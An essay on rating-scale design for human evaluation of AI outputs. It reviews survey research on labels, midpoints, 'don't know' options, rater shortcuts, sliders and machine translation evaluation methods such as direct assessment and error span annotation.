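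For a single item-specific question such as "How helpful is this answer?", five points are a sensible default. Two or three points lose information that raters could have given, and a slight loss of consistency could cancel the small gain expected from seven. Seven points make more sense if the scale is bipolar, because each side needs enough points to show degree, or if practiced raters regularly say that two answers with the same score differ in quality. Whether to drop the middle point is a separate decision. A project that can afford more judgments should usually spend the money on additional raters.

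## Labeling the points in words and numbers

A five-point helpfulness scale can have words on every point, such as "not at all", "slightly", "moderately", "very" and "extremely helpful", or only on the first and last. When only the ends are labeled, raters have to decide for themselves what a 3 means, and they may decide differently. Raters have less to guess when every point has words, although people also differ over what "slightly" means.

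### Words on every point or only at the ends

Most of the survey evidence favors full labeling. Maitland's *Should I label all scale points or just the end points* (2009) reports Alwin's 2007 comparison of seven-point scales from the US National Election Studies. Eleven fully labeled scales had a reliability of 0.719, compared with 0.506 for 26 endpoint-labeled scales. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a researcher would have to average two and a half answers on an endpoint-labeled scale to match the reliability of one answer on a fully labeled scale. But the two sets of scales asked about different things, so labels may explain only part of the gap.

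Saris and Gallhofer's meta-analysis is much larger, covering 1,023 questions from 87 multitrait-multimethod experiments. They found that full labeling improved reliability and had no significant effect on validity. If validity stays at 0.86 while reliability rises from 0.70 to 0.75, the share of all variation due to the quality being measured rises from 0.60 to about 0.64. The result is also evidence against the idea that labels only make people's answering habits more consistent, since stronger habits would have lowered validity.

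Labels seem to help most where people would otherwise have to guess. According to Maitland, less educated respondents benefit most. He also describes web experiments in which the color of a scale's shading changed people's answers, but not when every point was labeled in words.

In *How Do Respondents Attend to Verbal Labels in Rating Scales?*, Menold, Kaczmirek and colleagues (2014) tracked the eye movements of 47 people using seven-point scales and 47 using five-point scales to see whether they read the labels. Fully labeled scales were more reliable in these experiments, even though people were less likely to look at any particular label when there were more of them. People may only need to read the few labels near their own opinion. In later online experiments, reported in *Rating-Scale Labeling in Online Surveys*, Menold (2020) found that scales labeled with numbers took longer to answer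 and were less reliable than scales labeled with words.

The main evidence on the other side comes from an experiment that kept the questions the same for every scale. In *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles*, Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert (2010) criticize earlier comparisons for not separating the effects of format and content. They randomly assigned 1,207 Dutch-speaking men in Belgium to one of eight agree/disagree scales, which had four to seven points, with words on every point or only at the ends. Everyone rated 21 statements from unrelated marketing questionnaires. Because the statements had nothing in common, a person who agreed with most of them was probably doing so out of habit.

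Labeling every point made people more likely to agree with statements and less likely to use the end points. It also made them less likely to contradict themselves, for example by agreeing with both "I love this brand" and "I find this a very bad brand". The share of people who said they intended to try or buy a product ranged from 22.6% to 60.6%, depending on the scale.

In a second study, Weijters and colleagues asked 226 British people how much they liked activities such as going to the cinema, and how likely they were to do each one in the next two weeks. Liking predicted the stated likelihood better when the liking scale had labels only at the ends. Weijters and colleagues therefore recommend endpoint labels for studying how variables relate to each other, and full labels for reporting the answers themselves. By that reasoning, training data should come from endpoint-labeled scales.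 But the evidence is thin. Weijters and colleagues call the study preliminary, and the endpoint-labeled scale may have predicted better because the likelihood question also had words only at the ends, with percentages running from "definitely not" to "definitely will".

*The impact of frequency rating scale formats on the measurement* tested eight formats of a mood questionnaire on 741 German adults, with mixed results. A five-point scale with labeled ends and a fully labeled seven-point scale both had acceptable quality on every measure.

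For a question like "How helpful is this answer?", a five-point scale with a label on every point is still the better choice. The question contains no statement to agree with, so full labeling may not increase acquiescence. Raters would probably still tend to avoid the end points, but when most answers are good, that might usefully spread out scores that would otherwise all be 5s. Full labeling becomes impractical on longer scales because it is hard to find distinct adjectives for more than five or six points.

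### Choosing labels with evenly spaced meanings

Familiar sets of labels can distort ratings. *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters* examined why ratings of job performance cluster at the favorable end of the scale. It found that typical labels are more negative than people believe, which pushes ratings upward. If "moderately helpful" sounds like a complaint to people rating AI outputs, they will give an ordinary answer a higher rating.

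Designers can measure what labels mean by asking people to rate them, as Mohler, Smith and Harkness (1998) did in *Respondents' ratings of expressions from response scales*. For a feedback scale, a few dozen raters could place each candidate label on a line from 0 ("not at all helpful") to 100 ("completely helpful"). The designer would then choose labels whose average positions are close to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and avoid any label that different raters place far apart.

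Uneven spacing between labels matters when someone averages the scores. Suppose raters placed HelpSteer3's three middle labels, "slightly", "partially" and "mostly helpful", at 20, 35 and 80 (invented numbers). Two raters both call one answer "partially helpful", but for another answer one chooses "slightly" and the other "mostly". The two answers get the same average score, but using the raters' placements, the first averages 35 and the second 50. HelpSteer3's rule that "much better" means a gap of at least two points also assumes that all the steps are about the same size. If one rater scores both responses and only the order counts, uneven spacing does no harm.

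Some designers space labels unevenly on purpose. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual, advises choosing intermediate phrases that are closer in meaning to the central phrase than to the extremes, so that ratings spread out. Scores for model outputs often bunch near the top, so a designer could spread them out by using more labels for degrees of good and fewer for degrees of bad. Anyone who spaces labels unevenly should average the labels' measured positions instead of the numbers 1 to 5. Asymmetrical labels may also lower the quality of the ratings, since Saris and Gallhofer found that symmetrical labels tend to give higher reliability and validity.

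Translation can change the carefully chosen spacing between labels. The Belgian experiment translated "slightly agree" into Dutch as "eerder akkoord", which is arguably closer to "rather agree". Translators had checked the labels by translating them back into English, which shows that two phrases are similar but not that they are equally strong. Maitland considers it extremely difficult to translate fully labeled scales adequately. Smith (2004), in *Methods for Assessing and Calibrating Response Scales Across Countries and Languages*, treats equivalent response scales as a condition for comparing countries. Repeating the exercise with the 0-to-100 line in each language can identify phrases of matching strength. Scales with only two labels need less translation, but Maitland found little evidence that they produce more comparable data. The meaning of numbers also varies between cultures.

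### What the numbers add

Numbers beside the points can change how people interpret the words. In 1988, interviewers asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life, using an 11-point ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". Respondents were randomly assigned a ladder numbered from 0 to 10 or from −5 to +5. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) report in *Rating Scales* that 34% chose one of the six lowest points on the 0 to 10 ladder, compared with 13% on the −5 to +5 ladder. With both ladders converted to 0–10, the averages were 6.4 and 7.3, respectively.

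Schwarz and colleagues think people used the numbers to interpret the labels. Next to a 0, "not at all successful" means a lack of success, but next to a −5 it means failure, and few people think of their lives as failures. People might instead dislike giving themselves a negative score. To test this, Schwarz and colleagues asked 101 students to rate either themselves or their parents, and the numbers affected the ratings about equally in both cases.

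In a third experiment, 22 students read another person's answers instead of rating themselves, and made guesses about him. When he had rated his satisfaction with his health as −4 on the −5 to +5 scale, they guessed, on average, that he had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month. When he had chosen the equivalent point on the 0 to 10 scale, a 1, they guessed 1.0 times.

Later studies found the same effect. *The Effects of Numerical Labels on Response Scales* reports 31 experiments in eight self-administered surveys, in which people generally avoided zero and negative numbers. *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* found the same pattern when Germans rated six politicians. This task is closer to judging model outputs because the raters were not judging themselves.

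The numbers should match whether a scale measures the amount of one quality or runs between two opposites. A unipolar helpfulness scale should start at 0, so that the lowest point means "no help". A scale from "very harmful" to "very helpful" can run from −2 to +2, with 0 meaning neither. InstructGPT's scale ran from 1 ("worst") to 7 ("best"), which leaves it unclear whether a 1 means a useless answer or a dangerous one.

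When nearly everything being rated is good, negative numbers also make it harder to tell responses apart, because raters use only the positive half of the scale. On the German ladder, 35% of people chose +3, while 20% chose the equivalent point, 8, on the version without negative numbers.

Numbers may not be necessary. DeCastellarnau found that studies had not shown that including numbers affects data quality, but that a good match between the numbers and the words did matter. If every point has a verbal label, the designer can leave the numbers off the screen and have the software store them.

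### Anchoring the points with examples

Even well-chosen adjectives leave room for different standards. Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall proposed a remedy in 1963 for ratings of job performance. Their behaviorally anchored rating scales attach examples of actual behavior to points on the scale. Byerly (2021), in *Will the Number of Behavioral Anchors Increase Rater Accuracy in Performance Evaluations?*, describes five steps, which could be adapted to the tenant's question as follows:

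1. People who know the work write down specific examples of good and bad performance. A housing adviser might write "gives the deadline for the wrong state" or "includes a letter that the tenant can send to the landlord".
2. The developers group the examples under a few qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, and define each quality.
3. A second group of people who know the work receives the definitions and the unsorted examples, and assigns each example to the quality it illustrates best. This step is called retranslation, because it works like translating a text back into its original language to check the translation. The developers drop examples that the group scatters across several qualities.
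4. The same group rates how good or bad the performance in each example is. The average gives the example's position on the scale. The developers drop examples on which the ratings vary too much, typically those with a standard deviation above 1.5 on a seven-point scale.
5. The developers attach the best of the remaining examples to the scale.

Steps 3 and 4 catch different faults. People may agree that an example is about accuracy but disagree about how serious it is, or they may agree that it is bad but be unable to say which quality it belongs to.

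The process discards many examples. Sadacca, Kralj and colleagues (1994), in *The Development of Performance Evaluation Scales for First-Level Army Civilian Supervisors*, collected 841 examples from 93 supervisors and kept 600, mostly by removing illegible, fragmentary or duplicate ones. A second group of 66 supervisors sorted these into 12 categories, with at least 16 judging each example. At least half of the judges agreed on the category for 421 examples, and 325 of those also had consistent enough effectiveness ratings.

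Of the 325, 57% described very good supervision, about 40% described poor supervision and fewer than 3% fell in between, so Sadacca and colleagues had to write most of the descriptions for the middle level themselves. Byerly says such gaps arise because people asked for memorable examples tend to supply extreme ones and because judges agree less about average performance. Such a gap would be a serious problem for feedback data, where many answers are mostly right with one or two faults. The filter also removes examples whose value people really dispute. An answer without a disclaimer might be removed if the panel included the two psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers.

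Byerly also tested whether more examples help. Participants watched lectures by six university teachers and rated them on scales with either three or five examples. Accuracy, judged against expert ratings, did not differ significantly.

Studies comparing these scales with simpler ones have had mixed results. In *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed*, Borman and Vallon (1974) had pairs of supervisors at two hospitals rate nurses on a behaviorally anchored scale and on a simpler numerical scale. Supervisors agreed slightly more and were slightly more confident in their ratings with the behavioral scale, but they were less lenient and distinguished better between nurses with the numerical one. The behavioral scale came from another setting, and Borman and Vallon suspect that it suffered because the supervisors had not helped develop it or because some examples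 did not fit their hospitals. Hoffman (2012) notes that researchers have been disappointed by the results of the many studies on scale design.

### Scoring guides for raters of model outputs

The scoring guides that developers now give raters also describe what a response must do to earn each score, but the resemblance is mostly superficial. HelpSteer's guides describe the levels in general terms, and Wang and colleagues do not report having a second group sort sample responses to check that the levels are distinct.

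Guides plausibly raise agreement, but the evidence is weak. Agreement in HelpSteer2 rose partly because of filtering, and the three psychiatrists agreed poorly despite their written descriptors.

Different scoring guides produce different scores. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people independently wrote guides for the same business questions and used them to grade the same AI answers. The guides averaged 10.7 criteria. Only 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and on one question the scores ranged from 0% to 100%. The comparison covered only ten questions, and the graders may have differed in ways other than their guides.

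The quality of the guide matters too. *RubricBench* (2026) asked people to choose the better of two responses using guides written either by people or by a language model. They chose correctly 92% of the time with the human-written guides and 61% of the time with the model-written ones, where guessing would give 50%. Apparently no raters worked without a guide, so the experiment can't show whether the human-written guides helped or the model-written ones hurt. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the guide made model judges agree more with each other on one dataset, but not more with people.

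A direct test would randomly assign raters to judge the same responses with or without a guide, then compare the two groups' agreement and accuracy. Until someone runs one, a team can check its own guide with the retranslation step. It would collect about 50 real answers to questions like the tenant's, including many of middling quality, and ask raters who did not write the guide to sort them into its levels. If some put an answer at level 2 and others at level 4, the guide probably needs a clearer rule for that kind of answer. Answers that raters place consistently can go into the guide as examples.

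Finding examples need not be expensive. Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, built scales for job interviews from the answers of 68 people recruited online. A team rating model outputs can do this more easily because it can generate as many answers as it needs, including the mid-quality ones that people rarely think to write down.

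## Midpoints, "don't know" options and raters who take shortcuts

Labels and examples help only if raters read them. Judging long answers carefully is tiring, and a rater can usually get by with a score that looks reasonable. Settling for such a score is called satisficing, and it affects whether a scale should have a midpoint and a "don't know" option.

### How raters save effort

The social psychologist Jon Krosnick set out the theory of satisficing in 1991. In weak satisficing, a rater goes through all four steps from reading the question to choosing an option, but does some of them badly. For example, she might read the answer to the tenant's question only as far as the second paragraph, like its confident tone and give it a 4, missing the wrong deadline further down. In strong satisficing, she skips recall and judgment and picks a score that nobody is likely to question.

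Weak satisficers tend to agree with statements and take the first option that seems acceptable. Strong satisficers may give everything the same score, choose the midpoint, say "don't know" or pick at random. Repeating one score down a list is called straightlining, and Eckman and colleagues note that it is most common when a grid of questions shares the same response options. Raters are therefore more likely to straightline on a form that asks them to score five qualities on five similar scales.

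Raters who take the first acceptable option are harder to spot. In *Investigating response order effects in web surveys using eye tracking*, Höhne and Lenzner (2015) had 84 people answer four questions on six-point agreement scales, which began with "agree strongly" for about half of them and "disagree strongly" for the others. The order had a fairly small effect, which was more likely to appear on vertical scales than on horizontal ones. Eye tracking, which worked for 75 people, showed that they did not read all the options or give them equal attention. Höhne and Lenzner count this as support for the theory of satisficing, though skipping options isn't always careless, since anyone who has read "agree strongly" and "agree" can guess the rest of the scale. Using a horizontal layout and reversing the scale for a random half of the raters are still easy precautions.

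According to the theory, satisficing becomes more likely when the task is difficult, the person lacks the skills it requires, or motivation is low. Paid, repetitive rating mainly affects motivation. Höhne and Lenzner tie motivation to how close people feel to the topic and how useful they think the survey is, and a rater on her two-hundredth answer about somebody else's deposit probably has little of either. If the project pays per item, working faster also raises her hourly wage. Practice reduces the other two causes by improving her skills and making the task easier, though it doesn't shorten a 600-word answer or teach her landlord law.

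People also learn which answers save work. Eckman and colleagues describe survey respondents who discover that answering "yes" leads to follow-up questions and start saying "no". If a rating form requires a written justification only for the highest and lowest scores, raters will probably learn to avoid those scores.

Raters who are shown a suggested score can take another shortcut by simply confirming it. Eckman and colleagues report that suggested labels speed up the work, but that raters may trust them too much and leave errors uncorrected. Similarly, survey respondents who are reminded of their previous answer tend to report that it still applies.

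### Four reasons to give a 3

Suppose the answer to the tenant contains a good letter to the landlord but gives the wrong deadline, and four raters each give it 3 out of 5 for helpfulness.

| Rater | What happened | What the 3 means | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Read it all and found the whole answer passable | Truly average | Keep the score |
| Second | Thought the letter deserved a 5 and the deadline a 1 | Mixed good and bad | Correct the deadline and keep the letter |
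| Third | Couldn't tell whether the deadline was right | Unsure | Ask someone who knows the law |
| Fourth | Saw a long answer and clicked the middle | Not trying | Discard the score |

All four raters gave the answer a 3, but only the first judged it mediocre. Their perfect agreement makes the data look like a precise measurement of a mediocre answer. No analysis of these scores can separate the raters, because the scores are identical. The fourth rater may be identifiable from her speed or her pattern of scores on other answers, which a project can check after collection.

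Raters can mean different things by a 3. Stefkovics and Höhne (2024), in *Examining the Link between the 'Middle Means Typical' Heuristic and Answer Behavior*, study the tendency to read the middle of a scale as the typical case. If most of an assistant's answers are good, a rater who reads the scale this way gives a good but ordinary answer a 3, while a rater who goes by the labels, where 3 is "moderately helpful" and 4 is "very helpful", gives it a 4.

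Each of the first three meanings has its own remedy. Labeling the middle point makes it clearer that a 3 means a moderate amount of help. Separate questions about accuracy and clarity let the second rater give a 5 on one and a 1 on the other. The third rater needs a way to say that she can't judge.

### Removing the middle point

Some designers drop the midpoint so that raters can't use it to avoid taking a side. This loses little precision, since four points record almost as much information as five. But a rater who really thinks the answer is middling then has to report something she doesn't believe. Dropping the midpoint also doesn't help when a rater lacks the legal knowledge to judge the answer or hasn't read it.

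Experiments give little guidance on whether to include a midpoint. DeCastellarnau cites two studies in which offering a neutral point made people agree with statements more and use the end points less. She lists four more that found an effect on measurement quality and one that found a very small effect, but her review doesn't give the direction of these effects. She also cites an analysis by Alwin in which four points improved reliability on unipolar scales, while two, three and five points did so on bipolar ones. This fits the difference between the two kinds of scale. The middle of a bipolar scale is a distinct position, neither good nor bad, and people who hold it need an option for it. The middle of a unipolar scale is just another amount, so a scale with "slightly" and "very" but no "moderately" still has an option close to most opinions.

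### Direction first, then strength

Branching can show whether raters who choose the midpoint are hiding an opinion. It splits a bipolar question into two easier ones. A rater might first answer "Would this answer help the tenant, harm her, or neither?" If the rater chooses "help", the next choice is between a little, a moderate amount and a great deal. Three levels on each side and a midpoint make a seven-point scale.

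Another way to get seven points is to offer only two levels of strength on each side and ask people in the middle whether they lean one way. In *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs*, Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2007) compared the two designs in an online survey of 881 US adults, using questions about President Bush and military spending. They randomly offered people who took a side either two or three levels of strength. They then measured how well the answers predicted related opinions, such as how far the government should raise military spending.

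With the first question alone, people who approved most of Bush's performance wanted military spending 20.6 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than people who approved least. Across all the comparisons, follow-ups with two levels of strength increased such differences by an average of 1.95 points, and follow-ups with three levels increased them by 3.73.

Asking people who chose the midpoint whether they leaned to one side did not improve predictions. When Malhotra and colleagues gave the leaners their own scale points, predictions got slightly worse, by an amount that could be chance. Grouping the leaners with people who had chosen "a little" didn't help either. The leaners apparently belonged in the middle, which suggests that when people are pressed to take a side, many of their choices are close to noise. Leaving out the question also saved about eight seconds over three topics. A telephone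 survey that re-interviewed 675 people gave similar results.

Malhotra and colleagues limit their advice to midpoints with a precise label, such as "keep spending the same". A vaguer label like "about the same" could attract people who have a mild preference, so "neither helps nor harms" is better than "about neutral" on the tenant scale.

The size of the gains is less certain than it looks. Malhotra and colleagues compared branched scales with one another and with the first question alone, so part of the benefit may come from having more points. They rely on earlier work by Krosnick and Berent for the claim that two steps beat a single seven-point question. The slope they report can also get steeper without any rise in correlation, because the follow-up question makes scores less spread out. On a three-point scale, everyone with an opinion is at one end or the other, and the follow-up moves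 many of them toward the middle.

Rating work adds a complication. If only "help" and "harm" lead to a follow-up, "neither" is the quickest way to finish, and a rater with three hundred answers to go will notice. A designer could remove the incentive by giving "neither" a follow-up of its own, which asks for the reason and not the leaning:

- The answer contains nothing useful.
- Its good and bad parts cancel out.
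- I can't tell.

This costs the eight seconds again, but it also separates three different meanings of the middle point. It is a suggestion that needs testing.

### The dispute over "don't know"

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, analyzed nine experiments in three household surveys. The least educated respondents were the most likely to choose the option. According to the summary in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024), offering it reduced the number of usable answers without improving the rest. If the people who chose "don't know" really had no opinion, removing their guesses should have improved the data. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that many of them did have an opinion and used the option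 to avoid working it out. Other researchers add that "don't know" lets people conceal opinions they expect others to dislike. Many survey organizations now leave the option out.

The opposing view goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that many people have no opinion on many issues and answer more or less at random when asked. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Zaller and Feldman (1992) take a position in between. They argue that most people have no finished opinion to report and answer from whatever ideas come to mind at that moment.

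Elkjær and Wlezien tested these ideas on 4,810 Americans recruited online. Everyone got eight questions about whether they supported a policy and could skip any of them. A random half also saw a "don't know" option, and they chose it or skipped 15% of the time. The other half skipped 10 times out of 19,240, or 0.05%. A skip button is therefore a poor substitute for "don't know", and the InstructGPT screen, which had only a skip button, may have recorded many scores from raters who weren't sure.

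Between about 6% and 13% of respondents chose the option on most issues, but 20% chose it on the capital gains tax and 38.5% on the estate tax. Later in the survey the researchers asked some questions again without the option, and one respondent wrote to say that her second answer on the estate tax was "forced and therefore invalid".

Across the whole sample, the "don't know" option shifted the balance between support and opposition by an average of one percentage point, which could have been chance. This result supports Krosnick's side. But the option mattered for people who knew little about politics. Among those who got at most one of five factual questions right, it moved support by 5.6 points on an infrastructure bill, 7.2 on abortion and 10 on the estate tax, while well-informed people's answers to the same questions barely moved. On three of the eight issues, though, the less informed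 did not shift in the direction that Elkjær and Wlezien had predicted.

Random guessing can account for only part of this. If a share $g$ of people guess between two options and the rest favor a policy at rate $p$, the observed support is

$$(1-g)\,p + \frac{g}{2}$$

With a "don't know" option, 39% of the least informed favored keeping the estate tax, compared with almost 50% without it. Random guessing alone could produce a 10-point shift only if about nine in ten of these people were guessing. More likely, some people without the option leaned toward keeping the tax because of a simple association, as Zaller and Feldman's account would predict, or part of the shift is chance variation.

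Whether uninformed raters guess at random or lean toward one answer can change which answer wins. Suppose raters compare answer A, which gives the right deadline, with answer B, which is longer and gives the wrong one. Of the raters, 40% can check the deadline, and they prefer A 80% of the time. If the other 60% choose at random, A still wins 62% of the comparisons. This understates how strongly informed raters prefer A, but collecting more ratings will confirm that A is ahead. If the other 60% go by length and choose B 80% of the time, A wins only 44%, and more ratings will only make developers more confident in the wrong answer.

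A "can't judge" option is most useful for questions that require knowledge many raters lack, such as whether legal advice is correct. It is less useful for tone or clarity, because anyone who has read the answer can form a view and the option mostly lets raters avoid giving one.

Offering a "don't know" option also lowered average support across the eight policies from 67.3% to 58.8% of all respondents, although the balance among people who took a side was nearly the same. If a team adds the option between two evaluations, the share of raters who call a system's answers helpful could similarly drop even if the system hasn't changed. Teams can avoid this confusion by reporting the share of raters who couldn't judge and calculating the score only from the others.

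### What raters did with the option

There have been few experiments with raters, and Eckman and colleagues describe the two most relevant. Beck and others (2022) offered a "don't know" option to half of their raters. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. Bassignana and Plank (2022) had raters mark how the people and things named in a text are related, and let them flag a label as uncertain. Raters used the flag more in some genres than in others, and the model made more mistakes in those same genres.

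Eckman and colleagues read these results as preliminary evidence that the option provides useful information without encouraging satisficing. The first experiment suggests that paid raters won't abandon the task as soon as a form lets them. But an option that fewer than 3% use can move the distribution by no more than about three points, so the unchanged distribution is weak evidence about whether forced answers are accurate. Raters may also have avoided the option because they worried that using it would look like poor work. The second study had no comparison group without the flag, and some genres may be harder for both people and models.

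Neither study had raters judge long answers from a language model, where uncertainty is probably more common. Researchers could test a "can't judge" option on feedback data by randomly assigning raters to a form with or without it, using questions like the tenant's for which a lawyer has checked the answers. If the option mainly removes guesses, the remaining scores should match the lawyer's more closely. If it mainly gives raters an excuse not to judge, the form should produce fewer scores that match the lawyer's no better.

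The uncertainty flag loses no real opinions and marks at least some of the doubtful ones, an advantage that the dispute between Krosnick and Converse tends to obscure. A rater who flags a score still gives one, so the developer can keep it, give it less weight or send the answer to an expert.

The flag will miss some doubtful scores, because people tend to stand by an answer they have just given. Elkjær and Wlezien asked people after each answer how sure they were, and 79% of those who took a side on the estate tax said they were fairly or extremely sure. Yet 38.5% chose "don't know" on that question when it was offered. For questions of fact, it therefore makes sense to offer "I can't judge this" as an alternative to the score, not only as a note beside it.

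A "don't know" option should be visually separate from the rating scale. If it appears as a sixth button in the same row as a five-point scale, the middle of the row falls between the 3 and the 4, and raters who look for the middle may choose higher scores. DeCastellarnau reports that separating such options visually changes people's answers. In one study it increased reliability and reduced missing answers, although other researchers argue that separation draws attention to the option and makes people choose it more. Eckman and colleagues suggest reminding raters that the task is important if they often choose "don't know" or keep repeating one score, and asking those who click through quickly to slow down. In surveys, prompts about speed slowed people down without making them quit early.

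## Sliders, visual analogue scales and magnitude estimation

On a five-point scale, a rater who thinks the answer to the tenant is slightly better than "moderately helpful" has to round up or down. A continuous scale lets her choose any point in between. The best-known kind is the visual analogue scale, a line with words at its two ends. Psychologists used such lines to rate workers in the 1920s, and clinicians adopted them in the 1960s and 1970s to measure feelings that only the patient can report, such as pain and low mood. The usual clinical line is 100 millimeters long and runs from "no pain" to something like "worst pain imaginable". The patient marks a point on the line, and the score is its distance from the left end, so a mark at 62 millimeters is a score of 62. Clinicians mostly compare a patient's own scores before and after a treatment, so it matters little that another patient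 might mark the same pain somewhere else.

On a screen, a true visual analogue scale is still an empty line, and a marker appears where the rater clicks. A slider starts with a handle on the line, which the rater drags. Many sliders also show a number that changes as the handle moves, though PRISM's do not.

### Sliders against buttons

Survey research gives little reason to expect better data from line scales than from rows of buttons. DeCastellarnau lists three studies in which line scales were less reliable than ordinary rating scales or had more unanswered questions, and three in which the two performed about equally. Among studies of continuous scales in general, including those where people type a number, one found higher reliability than for rating scales, one found lower reliability and one found no difference. In a web experiment by Couper and others, line scales also took longer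 to answer than buttons and produced much the same distribution of answers.

Dragging seems to cause more problems than clicking. In *Sliders, visual analogue scales, or buttons*, Toepoel and Funke (2018) varied both the format and the device. People skipped more questions with draggable sliders than with buttons or clickable lines, and more on phones than on computers. Part of the difficulty on phones is physical. On a five-centimeter line with 101 positions, each position is about half a millimeter wide, so a fingertip one centimeter across covers about twenty of them. A rater can't reliably choose 62 over 63 on such a screen.

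DeCastellarnau cites two studies in which people who could give any number created their own categories, often multiples of 5. On a 0–100 slider, a rater who always does this is using a 21-point scale, and one who rounds to the nearest ten is using an 11-point scale. Hiding the slider's number should reduce deliberate rounding, but it also makes it harder for a rater to give the same score to two answers she considers equal.

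Evidence on where a slider's handle should start is inconclusive, according to DeCastellarnau's review. If the handle starts in the middle and the software records 50 when nobody touches it, a skipped question looks the same as a judgment that the answer was average. The software can require raters to move the handle before continuing, but a rater who means 50 then has to drag it away and back. A line with no handle until the rater clicks on it avoids both problems.

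Longer scales also need words along the line. *Do the Interior Labels of the SMEQ Affect Its Scores* tested a 0–150 scale of mental effort with nine labels along it. Lewis and Sauro asked 211 people to rate how hard five tasks were, such as finding the price of a phone on a website. One group saw the labels, and a second group, a month later, saw the scale without them. The second group's scores were about 15 points higher (10% of the range), and higher on every task. That group also rated the tasks a little harder on an ordinary question that both groups saw, so perhaps a third of the gap came from differences between the groups rather than from the labels. When Lewis and Sauro removed the inner labels from an ordinary short scale, the average hardly changed.

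### Scoring translations from 0 to 100

Continuous ratings of machine-written text have been used longest in machine translation. Each year the organizers of WMT, a conference that began as a workshop in 2006, collect translations from competing systems and have people judge them. Judges first rated fluency (how well the translation reads) and adequacy (how well it keeps the meaning) on five-point scales, and later ranked several translations from best to worst.

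Judges still often disagreed when they ranked translations. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues report in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone* that agreement between WMT judges, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.26 to 0.40 between 2011 and 2014. When judges ranked the same translations twice, their agreement with themselves was only 0.41 to 0.58. Most judges were researchers with a system in the competition, and they slightly favored their own systems. Ranking also doesn't show how much better one translation is than another, and the number of judgments it requires probably grows with the square of the number of systems.

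Graham and colleagues proposed what became known as direct assessment. A crowd worker, who needs to know only the target language, rates each translation on a continuous line, and the software stores the rating as a score out of 100. Graham and colleagues showed translations one at a time because they expected a good translation to lower the score of any other shown beside it.

Workers use the line differently, so the analysis standardizes each worker's scores:

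$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{the worker's average score}}{\text{standard deviation of the worker's scores}}$$

Suppose a strict rater, whose scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, gives one answer a 65. Her standardized score is +1.5. A lenient rater, whose scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 8, gives another answer an 84, which is +0.5. The strict rater was more impressed, despite her lower raw score, assuming both raters received batches of about the same quality. If she drew worse answers instead, standardizing her scores makes the 65 look better than it is.

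The quality check also compares workers only with themselves. Among the translations, the software hides pairs made up of a normal translation and a deliberately damaged copy. A careful worker scores the damaged copies lower on the whole, and the project discards the work of anyone who doesn't. Strict and generous workers can both pass, because the check doesn't require them to agree with an expert or with each other. HelpSteer2, by contrast, removed raters for disagreeing with their colleagues. But the damage in the copies is easy to see, so a rater could spot every scrambled sentence and still miss a wrong deadline in a fluent answer.

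Graham and colleagues tested the method by repeating WMT's 2012 evaluation for Spanish to English and English to Spanish. The crowd's scores ranked the systems consistently with the original evaluation and, with a comparable number of judgments, showed more statistically significant differences between them. Scoring one quality in one language direction cost about $40 per system.

WMT's organizers tried direct assessment alongside ranking in 2016. In his slides from that year's conference, *Direct Assessment*, Graham (2016) reported that the two methods correlated highly. Ranking took about eight hours of work per system, while direct assessment took about two and a half. Direct assessment became the official method in 2017, according to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025).

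### What translation researchers changed, and why

Direct assessment depends on workers noticing errors, and *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation* cites a study in which crowd workers caught fewer subtle errors than professional translators did. This weakness matters more as systems improve, because the remaining errors are subtle. WMT first added structure to the scale by having raters combine the 0–100 score with a seven-point scale in 2022 and 2023, as *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) describes.

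In 2024 WMT moved to error span annotation (ESA). The rater highlights each error in the translation, marks it as minor or major, and then scores the translation from 0 to 100. ESA simplifies an older method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professionals also sort each error into a category and a formula computes the score from the errors. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, expect ESA scores to be more robust than direct assessment scores because raters score each translation just after marking its errors.

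The 2025 evaluation also dropped the damaged copies, which Kocmi and colleagues considered costly and unreliable. Instead, every rater for a language completed the same fixed control task, so the organizers could see which raters were strict or erratic. Two raters scored each segment, usually a paragraph. The organizers ranked systems by plain averages of the unstandardized scores.

Marking errors first can make the scores less valid. Literary texts received the highest scores in 2025, which surprised Kocmi and colleagues. They suggest that raters who are looking for errors may give high scores to translations that contain none, even if the author's voice is lost. A rater looking for errors in the tenant's answer could likewise give 95 to a page of correct statements that leaves out what to do next.

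The latest version, *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), shows several translations on the screen at once. It replaces the free slider with steps of 5 and describes five score bands in words. For example, a translation scored 65–80 has minor inaccuracies and needs light proofreading, while one scored 45–60 is usable only after substantial revision. The old guidelines described only 0, 33, 66 and 100.

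They tested these changes separately from the side-by-side display, with professional translators judging English-to-Japanese translations from four sources, one of them human.

| | ESA, free slider | New version, one translation at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between two raters' scores | 15.9 points | 13.4 points |
| Average gap when one rater scores the same translation twice | 5.9 points | 5.5 points |
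| Errors marked per segment | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Time per segment | 151 seconds | 167 seconds |
| Stability of the ranking when part of the data is removed | 0.964 | 0.962 |

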